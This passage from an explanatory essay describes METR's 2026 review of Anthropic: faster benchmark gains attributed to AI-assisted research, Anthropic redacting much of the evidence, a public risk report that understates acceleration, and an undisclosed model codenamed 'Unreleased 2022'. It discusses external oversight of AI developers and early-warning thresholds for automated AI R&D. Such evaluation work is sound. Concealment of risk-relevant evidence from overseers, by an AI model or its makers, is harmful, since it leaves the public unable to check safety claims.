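The newest and most informative data points were unreleased models, as GPT-4 had been in 2022, and they also changed the conclusion about the speed of progress. METR estimated that since October 2025 the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at released models could still argue that, apart from one jump, the rate had hardly changed.

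An outsider who used the methods of 2020 to 2022 to estimate Anthropic's progress from the size of its training runs would also have missed this acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it, and attributed most of it to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research.

METR had inside access, but Anthropic had the right to redact any information that was not public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could reveal that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing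 the causes of the speed-up would be commercially damaging and would help other developers go faster. OpenAI and Anthropic had made much the same argument about announcing their models in 2022.

Readers must take METR's judgement largely on trust. Anthropic refused a few of METR's requests for data, and METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in several ways. METR does not accept payment for its work, which removes one conflict of interest, but it depends on the companies for access. Its conclusion was not especially convenient for Anthropic, which was about to sell shares to the public while its chief executive was calling for a slower pace.

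Unlike earlier outsiders, METR could also compare a public document with a private one. Anthropic had published a report on the risks from its models in August 2026 and gave METR a fuller version. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's finding that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers who had only the public report could not check either point.

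METR's assessment also mentioned a model codenamed "Unreleased 2022". It may be the first version of Claude, which Anthropic trained in spring 2022 and kept for research, or another model the company had never discussed. If it is another model, its existence stayed private for about four years, and the list of large runs finished before 2023 is still incomplete.
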